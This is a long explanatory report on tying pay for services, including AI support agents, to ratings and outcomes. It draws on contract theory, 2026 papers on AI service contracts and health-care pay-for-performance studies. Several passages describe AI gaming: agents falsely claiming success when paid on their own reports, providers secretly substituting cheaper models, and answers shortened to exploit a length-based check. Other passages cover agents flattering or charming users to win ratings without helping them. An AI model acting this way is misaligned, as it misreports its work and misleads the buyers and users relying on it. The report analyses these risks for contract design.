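### Ratings as a guide to future business

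Ratings may also help the buyer predict what its customers will do next year. John Hauser, Duncan Simester and Birger Wernerfelt modeled this idea in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (1994). In their model, employees divide their effort between work with short-lived effects and work with lasting effects, and they may care less about the future than the firm does. Customers base how much they buy on the firm's initial reputation, the employees' efforts and the price. Customers' reactions let the firm indirectly monitor how employees divide their effort. The weight on satisfaction depends on how precisely the firm can measure it and how strongly employees focus on the short term.

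A provider on a one-year contract is in a similar position to those employees. It gains little from rewriting the agent's instructions if the benefit will come after the contract ends, and this quarter's resolution count may not fall if it leaves them alone. Ratings could expose the neglect earlier. But the buyer loses future business from an unhappy user only if the user can leave, and someone in the middle of a year's insurance policy often can't. The three authors recommend measuring customers with different switching costs separately and weighting them differently. They would also survey former and potential customers, and ask about competitors' products. For a support agent, former customers would include people who gave up on it and now always phone.

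A bonus is not always the best way to raise customer satisfaction. In *Channel Coordination Mechanisms for Customer Satisfaction* (1995), Chu and Desai compare two ways for a manufacturer to motivate its retailers. A bonus based on a satisfaction index works better with a retailer that thinks short-term, while reducing the retailer's cost of satisfying customers works better with one that thinks long-term. If the same holds for AI agents, a buyer whose provider expects many renewals might get better results by correcting the buyer's own help articles that the agent relies on than by paying a bonus based on ratings.

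In all these models, a generous rating costs the user nothing. *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers*, by Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, examines an arrangement that changes this for departments serving other departments of the same firm. The receiving department chooses what percentage of its own bonus will depend on market results, and the supplying department's reward depends on that percentage. To overrate a poor supplier, the receiving department would have to stake more of its own pay on results the supplier had harmed.

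Employees who use an AI agent at work could have a comparable stake. In one set of simulations in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), the firm pays the AI provider 20% of the value of verified software fixes and the supervising employee a 10% bonus. The formula doesn't use ratings, but an employee paid this way would have a reason to report bad output. An airline passenger asking for a refund has no similar interest in the airline's results.

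### Bonuses at the buyer's discretion

The parties can leave part of the pay to the buyer's judgment when the buyer's evidence would not convince an arbitrator. For example, a manager might read 80 transcripts and get the impression that the agent charmed people without helping them. Economists including Baker, Robert Gibbons, Kevin Murphy, Bentley MacLeod and Jonathan Levin worked out the theory of such arrangements, often called relational contracts, between 1994 and 2003. The buyer saves money by declaring the work poor, and only the value of future business discourages it from doing so. Holmström had already noted in 1979 that firms use unwritten information about their employees in this way, and keep their promises because they care about their reputation in the labour market.

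The buyer's promise to pay a discretionary bonus is credible when the buyer expects to gain more from keeping the provider than the bonus costs. Suppose the buyer gains $300 a month more from this provider than from the next best one, and there is a 10% chance each month that they part for unrelated reasons. Ignoring interest, the expected future gain is $300 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or $2,700, so the buyer would rather pay a $2,000 bonus than lose the provider. If the monthly chance of parting is 20%, the expected gain is only $1,200, and the provider should not believe the promise. Discretionary bonuses are therefore likely to work badly where buyers can switch AI providers quickly and a cheaper rival appears every few months.

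A good formula contract can also weaken the promise. If the parties could fall back on one that preserved $200 of the $300, the buyer would lose only $100 a month by cheating, and the largest credible bonus would drop to $900. But if the formula already motivates some effort, the bonus doesn't need to motivate as much.

The buyer and provider may also honestly disagree about how good the work was, and a provider that believes it did well will treat a withheld bonus as a broken promise. One remedy is for the buyer to pay the $2,000 either way, to the provider if it judges the work good and to a charity if it judges the work poor. The buyer then has no financial reason to be harsh, although the two firms together lose the money whenever the charity gets it. Paying the money to users instead of a charity would be a mistake if their ratings guided the decision, because they would profit from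 giving low ratings.

Discretionary payment suits ratings that the provider can inflate, because the buyer can treat a high score as one piece of evidence and disregard it after reading the conversations. Under a formula, the buyer has to pay on the score regardless.

### What recent work on AI services adds

Several papers from 2026 apply contract theory to AI services, mostly to the provider's hidden choice of which model does the work. A provider can charge for a strong model and secretly run a cheaper one. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that the usual pricing doesn't prevent this. Payment per token, a small chunk of text, can encourage wordiness, and a flat subscription can encourage answers that cost little to produce. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, who attributed a decline in its performance on complex engineering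 tasks to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose paying for performance to get providers to use the stronger model, assuming that providers, and perhaps the agents themselves, maximise payment minus cost.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives to the agent in its prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated computing resources task by task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A payment clause should therefore target the firm that decides how much computing to use, and there is little point in telling the agent about the bonus. Su's theoretical model also shows that a bonus based on the agent's own report of success is useless,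 because the agent's best choice is then always to claim success. Payment per resolved conversation carries a milder form of that risk when the seller counts the resolutions.

A small incentive may not change which model the provider uses. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let the provider choose both a model and an effort level, such as a token budget, and pay it a share of the value it produces. They find a threshold share at which the provider switches models. Suppose the stronger model costs the provider 8 cents more per conversation and is worth 20 cents more to the buyer. With a 30% share, the provider would earn only 6 cents more by switching, so it stays with the weaker model. It switches only if its share is above 40%. Raising the share from 10% to 30% might lead the provider to increase the weaker model's effort, but not to switch to the stronger model.

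Buyers can usually cancel, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can undermine simple payment rules. If a buyer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider gets a single payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest expected cost of reaching a success. In the paper's coding data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus costs more than three times as much, so the provider would choose Sonnet. If a buyer instead pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider is never paid, because that failure has already broken the run.

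Velasevic and colleagues' solution pays a fixed sum if the record so far is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheap one. With success rates of 61% and 50%, the provider would need at least six successes in ten tasks to be paid. They also give a version for a buyer who knows only the promised level of quality. The buyer keeps a tally that starts at 1, falls after each good result and rises after each bad one, and withholds payment only if the tally ends above a limit such as 20. With that limit, a provider that keeps to the promised level loses its payment at most one time in 20, no matter when the buyer decides to stop.

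This version could work with ratings, because they always lie between fixed limits. In the running example, a provider whose true rate of good ratings is exactly 85% would miss the target in about half of all months by chance. With the tally, a good rating might multiply the total by 0.85 and a bad one by 1.85. The 679 good answers out of 800 that cost the provider $2,000 in the original contract would leave the tally far below 20, and the provider would be paid. However, a provider with a true rate of 82% would also nearly always be paid. Multipliers closer to 1 would detect smaller shortfalls, given enough answers.

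### Paying for a closer look only when it is needed

Holmström pointed out in 1979 that a buyer can save money by investigating only after a bad result. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz et al., 2026) develops this idea for AI. The buyer first sees a crude, free signal, and the contract specifies in advance which signals trigger a more accurate but costly inspection.

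The test uses data from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with answers from many models. The provider secretly chooses between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The free signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. An inspection costs 30 cents and compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. A winning answer is assumed to be worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspects every short answer and pays 47 cents if it wins.

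The provider then does best by using GPT-4o, and the buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt. The adaptive contract remains better when the cost of inspection is raised or lowered by up to a factor of five. Across resamples of the prompts, it was strictly better in about 90% of cases, typically by 1.5% to 21%.

The contract barely makes GPT-4o the most profitable choice. By the paper's rounded figures, the provider earns about 4.6 cents per answer after costs with GPT-4o and about 4.5 cents with either of the cheaper models. The contract would also be easy to game, because the paper's analysis covers only the provider's choice of model. A provider could also tell GPT-4o to keep every answer under 250 characters. GPT-4o's short answers won 46% of their comparisons, making them worth about 22 cents each, compared with 3 cents for a long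 answer. The win rate would probably fall if every answer had to be short, but even GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answers won 22% of the time, making them worth 10 cents each.

These papers mostly address noise and cost-cutting, and human ratings barely appear in them.

| Paper | Main assumptions | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen | Providers or agents maximise payment minus cost; the buyer cannot see which model answers | None of its own; it retells the AlpacaEval study |
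| Su | One agent works for the same owner over many tasks; effort is hidden and checking is costly | None; tasks with checkable results, and a simulation |
| Sreenivas and Larson | More effort improves quality by less and less; the provider gets a fixed share of the value | None; the MATH and MMLU-Pro benchmarks |
| Velasevic and colleagues | The buyer has bargaining power and may stop at the worst moment for the provider; the provider chooses between two policies | None; pass/fail coding tests |
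| Saig and colleagues | The buyer commits to the rules; payments cannot be negative; the buyer knows how often each model gets each result | Unclear; a caption calls the comparisons human-annotated, but the text takes only their cost from human evaluation |

Even if people made the AlpacaEval comparisons, they were judging answers side by side, not reporting their own experience as users. None of the five papers gives the provider the option of pleasing the rater. In the model above, that option can reduce the proper weight of a rating to zero.

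Selective inspection could still help with that problem if the buyer used ratings, which are easy to collect, to choose which transcripts a person should spend time reading. The buyer would read low-rated conversations if they suspected neglect and high-rated ones if they suspected flattery. Reading a random tenth of the 700 highly rated conversations in the running example would take three and a half hours a month.

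Saig and colleagues found that when checks are random, the buyer can in theory always save money by checking less often and promising a larger reward when it does check. At the extreme, it offers an enormous sum that it will almost never have to pay. They prevent this by requiring that an inspection can reduce the payment but never increase it. Under this rule, a support agent's provider would be paid for a good rating unless a check showed that the agent had misled the user.

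## Did paying health providers on patients' reports improve care?

The best evaluations found little or no improvement. Medicare paid American hospitals partly on the HCAHPS patient survey, and their ratings rose no faster than those of hospitals outside the programme. In Stockholm, patients' answers about pain after back surgery did not change when the region tied payment to those answers. Patients' reports improved at two American health plans after the plans introduced incentives, but neither gain was measured against a comparison group. These results don't prove that such payment can't work, because most of the schemes gave hospitals and clinics very little to gain from a realistic improvement.

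Eriksson, Tropp and colleagues (2020), in *A pain relieving reimbursement program?*, describe research on tying pay to outcome questionnaires as limited. Reviews of performance pay in general are inconclusive. A 2021 Cochrane review, quoted by Siciliani, Wyatt and colleagues (2024) in *Contracting for health outcomes*, found mixed effects that depended on the scheme's design, the extra funding and the setting. Roland and Dudley (2015) were more favourable. They wrote that some studies showed improvement and others showed none, but they knew of no study in which performance pay had significantly worsened the measures it rewarded.

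### American hospitals and the HCAHPS survey

Medicare's hospital programme, which began in 2011, redistributes a lot of money in total but not much per hospital. According to *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*, it redistributed about $1.9 billion in 2019. A quarter of that depends on patients' survey answers, which averages about $160,000 for each of roughly 3,000 hospitals, or $20,000 for each of the eight survey measures.

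*Patient hospital experience improved modestly* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) covers 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014, and compares the 3,033 in the programme with the 419 outside it. The main measure was the share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10. The programme redistributed a smaller share of hospitals' payments in those years.

| Average yearly rise in that share | Hospitals in the programme | Other hospitals |
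|---|---|---|
| Before the payments (2008–2011) | 1.51 points | 1.28 points |
| After they began (2011–2014) | 0.56 points | 0.47 points |

Improvement slowed in both groups. Papanicolas and colleagues estimate that it slowed by 0.14 points a year more in the programme hospitals (95% confidence interval from 0.56 points more to 0.30 points less). Even at the favourable end of that interval, three years of payments would have added only 0.9 points, or fewer than one extra patient in 100 giving a 9 or 10. The study detected no benefit, and its results make a large one unlikely.

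Patients also report in the survey whether they would recommend the hospital, but Medicare does not base payment on that answer. Responses to this question followed the same pattern as the overall rating. This is only a weak check, since anything that pleases patients probably raises both. Of the other measures, only cleanliness differed significantly between the groups, with programme hospitals doing slightly worse. With ten measures, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

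Papanicolas and colleagues found no significant difference between the trend in the quarter of programme hospitals with the lowest ratings in 2008 and the trend outside the programme. These hospitals might have benefited most, because the programme rewards improvement as well as high scores. They gained 10 points by 2014, compared with 1.3 points for the top quarter, but most of that gain came before the payments.

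Other evaluations had similar results. The Incidental Economist's *Fueling my pay for performance skepticism* quotes an evaluation of the programme's first period, which estimated a change of −0.30 percentage points in a combined patient-experience score, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.19. AONL, an association of nurse leaders, summarises a later evaluation in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which covered four years and also found no meaningful gain in patient experience compared with hospitals outside the programme. Deaths fell among patients with pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks or heart failure.

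The main weakness of the 2017 study is its comparison group. Of the 419 hospitals outside the programme, 379 were "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. The other 40 were in Maryland, which has its own hospital payment system with quality incentives. Papanicolas and colleagues repeated the analysis with hospitals matched on size, ownership, teaching status and location, and again found no effect. Matching can't remove every difference, but the remaining differences are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

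A more important limit is that Medicare had been publishing the survey scores since 2008. Ratings rose fastest in the three years after publication began, so hospitals may have made the easy improvements before any money depended on them. Some may also have started early because they knew the payments were coming. An executive of the American Hospital Association made a similar point about the four-year evaluation.

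Roland and Dudley describe separate evidence that publicising hospitals' performance improves it, from a natural experiment in Wisconsin. A business alliance published a performance report on hospitals in the Madison area. Hospitals elsewhere in the state had the same data collected but not publicised. The Madison hospitals took on more improvement work and improved more over time.

The Medicare studies therefore measure what a small payment adds when a hospital's scores are already public. Scores under a private contract for a support agent are usually not published, so payment might have a larger effect there.

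### Back surgery in Stockholm

Region Stockholm, the authority that funds health care in the Swedish capital, put much more money at risk for each patient. Its scheme for planned spine surgery began in October 2013 and works as follows:

1. The clinic registers the operation in one of five categories, such as removing part of a slipped disc or fusing vertebrae.
2. The region pays the clinic a single sum in advance for all care related to the operation over the next year, including complications and repeat surgery. It adjusts the sum for the patient's age, sex and other illnesses.
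3. This sum already includes the performance payment that the region expects the patient's answer to earn. The prediction comes from past patients' answers in Swespine, the national register of spine surgery.
4. A year after the operation, Swespine asks the patient how the leg or back pain compares with before. The clinic plays no part in collecting the answer.
5. The region compares the answer with the prediction. It pays the clinic more if the patient did better than predicted, and takes money back if the patient did worse.

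The prediction sets the payment, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose the performance payment is €1,500 if the patient reports that the pain has gone (40%), €1,300 if it is much better (35%), €1,000 if it is slightly better (10%), €500 if it is unchanged (10%) and nothing if it is worse (5%). The percentages are the shares of similar past patients who gave each answer. The average payment is then €1,205, which the region pays in advance. If the patient's pain has gone a year later, the clinic gets another €295, and if it is worse, the clinic returns the whole €1,205.

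For a patient with a better outlook, the prediction might be €1,350. An answer of "much better" would then cost the clinic €50, instead of earning it €95 as with the first patient. The clinic therefore has less reason to prefer patients who are likely to do well anyway.

Eriksson and colleagues report the actual adjustments, averaged over the patients who gave each answer.

| Pain after one year | Average adjustment | Share of the advance payment |
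|---|---|---|
| Gone | +€302 | +6% |
| Much better | +€92 or −€44, depending on the prediction | +1% or −1% |
| Slightly better | −€317 | −5% |
| Unchanged | −€862 | −12% |
| Worse | −€1,445 | −18% |

Clinics had much more to lose than to gain, partly because of the method. Most patients improve, so the predicted answer is already close to the best possible one, which leaves clinics little room to exceed it.

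The study covers 10,389 patients who had surgery between 2006 and 2015, 3,651 of them after the scheme began. In both periods, 71% answered the pain question, and 78% of those who answered reported at least a slight improvement. The distribution of answers did not change significantly. Answers to two other questionnaires, on quality of life and disability, did not change significantly either, though they did not affect payment. So the scheme did not reduce pain, but it also did not draw providers' attention away from the rest of the patient's health.

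The scheme may still have had a small effect. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Eriksson and colleagues estimate that the odds of improvement were 7.5% higher under the scheme, with an interval from 5% lower to 22% higher. From a baseline of 78%, that interval runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about three.

The study has no comparison region, and Stockholm changed several things at once. Besides the pain payment, it introduced the single payment for a year's care, let patients choose among clinics at a fixed price, and removed the limit on how many operations a private clinic could perform. Judging by the study's patient numbers, operations rose from about 870 a year to about 1,620. A clinic that nearly doubles its work may operate on people who have less to gain, or have less time for each patient, and either could cancel out any benefit from the pain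 payment. The data cover only the scheme's first 27 months and include some patients of public hospitals, which were not part of the scheme.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest another reason for the result. Clinics never saw the performance payment as a separate amount, only the correction a year later, when a surgeon might have trouble connecting it with anything in particular.

### Hip and knee replacements in England

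In England, the National Health Service (NHS) tied a similar share of the price to a much easier test. Its "best practice tariff" for hip and knee replacements began in 2014. According to the National Joint Registry's page *Best Practice Tariff*, the aim was to reduce unexplained differences between hospitals in the results that patients reported.

*Trust compliance with best practice tariff criteria*, by Vanhegan, Sankey and colleagues, lists four conditions for an extra payment as they stood in 2018. Two concern the data a hospital sends to the registry. The hospital must also get at least half of its patients to fill in a questionnaire before surgery, and its patients' average health gain must not be significantly below the national average. A hospital must meet all four conditions to receive any of the extra payment, which adds about £560 to a price of around £5,000 per operation.

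The NHS measures the gain by comparing questionnaires from before surgery and six months after, adjusting for differences between patients. A hospital fails if its average is more than three standard deviations below the national figure in one year, or more than two below it for two years running. By chance alone, a hospital with exactly average results would fail in only one or two years out of a thousand, and it would earn nothing extra by becoming excellent. The clause therefore gives a strong incentive to the few hospitals near the limit and almost none to the rest.

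The questionnaires were a more common obstacle. Using figures from before the tariff, Gutacker, Street and colleagues found in *Should English healthcare providers be penalised* (2015) that many hospitals were below the 50% threshold for questionnaires, though far fewer were after allowing for chance.

Vanhegan and colleagues at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London found that their organisation had never received the extra payment. It had merged with another hospital, which was still submitting its questionnaires under its old code, so the official return rate was only 31%. When staff resubmitted the data under the right code, the rate rose to 90% and the organisation became eligible for about £466,000 a year. The surgeons did not have to operate any differently. Fixing the records is a legitimate way to earn the money, but it isn't what a buyer paying for better results hopes to get.

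Patients' results improved slightly while the tariff was in force. Sabah, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Early patient-reported outcomes following primary hip and knee replacement have improved*, analysed 277,430 hip and 308,007 knee replacements from April 2013 to March 2020. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that scores after surgery rose by 0.15 points a year for hips and 0.21 for knees, on a scale from 0 to 48. They treat 8 points for a hip and 7 for a knee as the smallest change that matters to a patient, and at 0.21 points a year, knee scores would take about 33 years to rise by 7 points.

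The tariff may not have caused even this small rise. The average gain from knee surgery rose from 14.6 points in 2009/10 to 17.1 in 2019/20, and it was already rising before 2014. Over the same decade, hospitals adopted faster recovery programmes, and national bodies began to examine new implants more closely and publish surgeons' results. Sabah and colleagues did not set out to test the tariff's effect, and because the tariff applied throughout the English NHS, there is no obvious group of English hospitals to compare with.

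### Drug treatment in England

From 2012, eight areas of England paid drug-treatment services partly on results, and each area chose how much of the payment depended on them. Some results came from records, such as whether a client completed treatment and did not return. Clients reported others, such as whether they still used the drug, usually in interviews with the service's staff, whose employer's income could depend on the answers.

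In 2015, Mason and colleagues published an evaluation of the first year, comparing the pilot areas with the rest of England. Clients in the pilot areas became less likely to complete treatment and more likely to decline to continue with it. This is an exception to Roland and Dudley's observation that performance pay had not worsened the measures it rewarded.

The result is discouraging, but it has limitations. Services may have become stricter about recording a treatment as complete, since they would lose money if the client came back. The areas had also applied to take part, and one year is short for treatment that often lasts longer. Most importantly, services record completion themselves, so the finding does not show what paying on clients' own answers alone would do.

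### The gains in Michigan and Massachusetts

Two American health insurers have reported better results. Health Plus of Michigan began paying primary-care doctors partly on patient surveys in 2007, the same year that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts developed a contract with targets for both clinical care and patient experience. *Using Patient-Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice* (Schlesinger, Grob and Shaller, 2015) reports that every survey measure rose steadily in Michigan over five years, and that similar improvements followed in Massachusetts. It doesn't give the size of either gain, the share of doctors' income at risk, or the results of comparable doctors without the incentive.

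Patients' ratings of the hospitals in Medicare's programme rose by more than half a point a year for three years after the payments began. Ratings of hospitals outside the programme rose almost as fast, so crediting the whole rise to the payments would overstate their effect.

The rise in Massachusetts had at least one other likely cause, the publication of patients' ratings of doctors' practices. Schlesinger and colleagues mention that regional groups published these ratings in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Washington State, and that scores rose in all three. The Massachusetts insurer's contract can't explain the rise in Minnesota or Washington. Roland and Dudley warn that such efforts usually combined publication with other help for doctors, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to any one part. The incentives may still have contributed, but the trends don't show how much.

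Evidence from California is somewhat stronger because it compares medical groups with different incentives. Schlesinger and colleagues cite a study in which patients reported better coordination and better treatment by staff in groups where a substantial share of revenue depended on patient surveys. Groups that emphasised efficiency had lower scores for communication between doctors and patients. However, a group that chooses to reward patient experience probably cares more about it to begin with. Several aspects of patient experience also improved in a Dutch experiment that tied a quarter of the incentive money to patients' reports, the same fraction as in Medicare's hospital programme.

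### Why were the effects so small?

The schemes may have put too little money at risk or used measures that hospitals and doctors could barely influence, or payment may be a poor way to improve what patients report.

The payments to American hospitals may have been too small to have much effect, as Papanicolas and colleagues suggest. In *Paying for health gains*, Siciliani, Gaughan and colleagues (2021) suggest the same about hospital schemes in general, where the bonus is typically about 5% of revenue.

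Clinics in Stockholm stood to gain little extra income by improving, even though a bad result could cost a clinic 18% of its payment. Suppose a clinic found a way to move 5 patients in every 100 from "unchanged" to "much better". It would avoid repaying about €860 for each of the five, or €4,300 in all. Spread over the 100 patients, that is €43 each, or about 0.6% of an advance payment of roughly €7,000. A better screening process or more physiotherapy could easily cost more than €43 per patient.

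The English tariff is a more extreme case. It puts about a tenth of the price at risk, but a hospital safely above the limit gains nothing by improving. Siciliani, Gaughan and colleagues estimate that to raise the average hip score by 1.13 points, one standard deviation of the differences between hospitals, the NHS would have to pay between £45 and £226 per patient for each extra point. The amount depends on the assumptions about costs. These figures come from a model, not from hospitals' actual responses, but they show how a payment could reward every hospital for improving.

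A standard deviation of 1.13 points is small beside the 8 points that matter to a patient, so the best hospitals are not far ahead of the average one. Paying a typical hospital to catch up with the best would produce only a modest gain. Hospitals may still be able to influence the measure more than this spread suggests, because those that use similar methods will get similar results until one of them finds something better.

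American hospital ratings have more room to rise. In 2008, an average of 77% of patients gave a 9 or 10 in the top quarter of programme hospitals, compared with 52% in the bottom quarter. Papanicolas and colleagues argue that ratings had not reached a natural ceiling, because many hospitals were well above the national average. But part of the gap is beyond a hospital's control. They also cite evidence that large hospitals and those with many patients who don't speak English get lower scores, and that Medicare's adjustment does not fully correct for this.

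Payment probably does change what doctors do in some cases. From 2004, British family doctors could earn about 20% of their practice's income from a scheme with 146 measures, most of them clinical. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, the rewarded parts of care did better than expected from earlier trends, while the unrewarded parts did worse. This study lacks an outside comparison group too, but a general trend would not easily push rewarded and unrewarded care in opposite directions within the same practices. Only two of the 146 measures concerned patients' experience, and continuity of care declined. The scheme shows that a large payment can redirect doctors' effort, and that patients can lose by it if the formula mostly rewards things other than their experience.

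Doctors may also want better ratings without knowing how to get them. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a study that compared British practices by how they used patient surveys. Practices that only ran a survey had no better clinical results than those that ran none, while those that worked out a response together had results 3% to 10% better. The difference may not come from the surveys, since well-run practices are probably more likely both to discuss them and to get better results for other reasons. But it fits the idea that money alone is not enough.

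None of these evaluations can separate the three explanations. The hospitals in Medicare's programme all faced about the same small percentage, so the study shows that this incentive did little, but it can't show what an incentive ten times as large would have done. Stockholm changed the money, the number of operations and the form of contract at the same time. The English figures have no comparison group, and the Michigan and Massachusetts trends can't establish that there was an effect.

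An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning hospitals to have different shares of their payment at risk, such as 0.5%, 5% and 20%, and giving a random half of each group practical help with improving patients' experience. If ratings rose only at the higher shares, the earlier schemes offered too little money. If ratings rose with help but not with money, hospitals could influence the measure, but payment was the wrong way to improve it. If neither raised ratings, the measure was probably a poor basis for payment. Siciliani, Wyatt and colleagues recommend knee replacement as a prime candidate for a trial of payment by outcome, though a trial with a single payment rule could not separate all these explanations.

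The buyer of an AI agent can find out before signing whether the provider can influence the ratings. The provider can run an improved version in a random half of conversations for a month, and both firms can see whether users rate it higher. A surgeon would need years to learn as much about a new surgical technique.

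## How do providers raise ratings without improving the service?

Providers can choose which measures count, exclude unhappy users, press users for high marks, start from an unusually low score or measure when scores happen to be high. They can also please users in ways that harm those users. Studies of doctors and car dealers document selective reporting, exclusions and pressure, though the worst abuses seem fairly rare. So far, the case against manipulated starting scores and well-timed final ones is based on arithmetic. Little evidence supports the best-known complaint, that patient surveys pushed doctors to prescribe opioids.

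### Choosing which measures count

Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts the pay of about 880,000 clinicians. It lets a practice report any six of nearly 300 quality measures and scores the practice against others that report the same ones. A practice can therefore earn more by picking measures it already does well on. In *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for this behaviour in two earlier programmes.

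From 2014, practices with at least 100 clinicians had to publish their scores on CAHPS, the family of patient-experience surveys that includes HCAHPS. In a separate programme that adjusted their pay for quality and cost, they could choose whether the CAHPS scores counted. They had to include all 11 parts of the survey or none, and they learned each year's scores only after those scores could have affected their rating. Roberts and colleagues ranked 301 practices by their first CAHPS scores and tracked their choices.

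| Practices that let their CAHPS scores count | Best fifth | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Two years later | 96.3% | 67.9% |

The first-year gap of 13 points could be chance, but the later gap of 28.4 points (95% confidence interval from 9.4 to 47.5) is hard to explain that way. By then the practices had seen their earlier scores, which predicted the next ones well. Roberts and colleagues call the pattern consistent with gaming. That cautious wording seems right, since motives can't be determined from their data. More than two thirds of the worst fifth still volunteered their scores, perhaps because pay depended on many measures and the benefit of leaving one out was uncertain.

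Making the measure compulsory removes the choice, but it may not improve care. Roberts and colleagues also compared practices of 111 to 150 clinicians, which had to publish their scores, with practices of 50 to 89, which did not. They used 21,738 patients' answers to a separate Medicare survey from 2011–2013 and 2015–2016, and adjusted for patients' health, education and income. The combined experience score (0 to 100) rose by 0.05 points less in the larger practices, or 0.03 standard deviations of the differences between practices. The interval ran from 0.64 standard deviations lower to 0.58 higher, about one point either way. None of the five parts of the score changed significantly.

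Publication may still have a modest benefit. After 2014, the share of practices that published rose by only 32 percentage points more among large practices than among the others, so comparing the two groups understates any effect. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and found some evidence that publication improves patients' experience.

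A buyer of an AI agent should name the measures at signing and count all of them. Suppose an agent's satisfaction score is 88% in chat, 84% by email and 80% by phone, with equal numbers of ratings. The overall score is 84%, which misses an 85% target, but the provider meets the target if it is allowed to report chat alone. Compulsory measures have a drawback when providers do very different work, which is why Medicare allowed the choice, but a buyer with one agent rarely has that problem.

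Providers may also choose whether to accept performance pay. Roberts and colleagues cite a study of the same pay programme's voluntary first year, which found that practices with better scores were more likely to accept it. A provider may therefore agree to a ratings clause only because it expects to meet the target.

### Leaving people out of the calculation

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, the payment scheme for British family doctors, bases payment for many clinical measures on the percentage of patients with a disease who received the right care or reached the right result. A practice may leave a patient out of this calculation by reporting an exception if the patient is terminally ill, refuses treatment or has ignored three invitations to attend. Without such a rule, doctors would lose money by respecting a refusal.

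Suppose a practice has 100 patients with heart disease and has controlled the blood pressure of 60. Its payment rises with the percentage of patients controlled, up to 70%. The practice can reach 70% by treating ten more patients successfully or by reporting 15 of the uncontrolled patients as exceptions, which removes them from the calculation and leaves 60 out of 85, or 70.6%.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, tested whether 916 Scottish practices improperly excluded ("excepted") patients from quality measures to raise their scores. In the second year, the payment per point rose by 75%, but extra exceptions could earn more only for practices that had been below the upper limit on a measure in the first year. Those practices excepted 8.55% of patients in the second year, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. Between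 11% and 15% of their exceptions may have been improper, depending on which of the paper's estimates is used.

The same paper also reports, however, that the average practice could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income, so most doctors were doing more than the formula rewarded.

A small number of English practices also seem to have earned high scores by excluding many patients, according to a 2006 study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009). The median rate of these exclusions, called exceptions, was 6%, and each extra 1% was associated with 0.31% higher reported achievement. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (2012) reports a median rate of 2.7% across 8,229 practices in 2008–09. Logistical reasons accounted for 41% of exceptions, patients' refusals for 30% and medical reasons for 19%.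 Practices that had missed the maximum payment the year before reported more refusals, which looks suspicious. All exceptions, proper and improper, added £30.8 million to the scheme's cost, or 58 pence per patient.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether an exception was proper. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues, 2025) reports that excepted patients are slightly more likely to be old, be poor and have several illnesses, and more likely to die in the following year. Practices may be dropping difficult cases or sparing dying people pointless checks. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* found fewer exceptions in practices that had left the scheme, but its data could not show whether exceptions in the practices that stayed were justified.

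Health authorities checked the data of practices with unusually high or low exception rates, according to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*. But they often did not have the reasons for the exceptions. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, cites guidance that the national computer systems could not produce accurate figures for each reason, so the authorities would report only totals.

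A provider could also raise a support agent's score by excluding bad ratings. If 660 of 800 ratings are good, the score is 82.5%. A provider that can reclassify 24 of the 140 bad ratings as spam or abuse raises the score to 85.05% and earns the bonus. The contract should list the grounds for exclusion and require the provider to record the ground before anyone sees the rating. The buyer can also ask for the score with and without exclusions. Strict rules will sometimes count a bad rating the provider didn't deserve, but slightly lowering the target is a simpler remedy than adding exceptions. Medicare's ACCESS model takes this approach with its 50% threshold.

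### Pressing users for high marks

Car manufacturers survey buyers, and the results can affect a dealer's stock of popular models and a salesperson's pay, as Edmunds' *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* explains. In Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015), one salesperson said that an 8 out of 10 for the dealership's snacks could cost $100 of a $150 commission. Because a single answer can matter this much, salespeople have good reason to beg customers for high scores.

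TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) collected 1,728 responses from American and Canadian car owners about their purchases to find out how common the practice was. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What the salesperson or manager did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problem instead of having the buyer report it | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores, without begging | 28% |
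| Said that a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Offered a gift in exchange for help with the survey | 2% |
| Never mentioned the survey | 25% |

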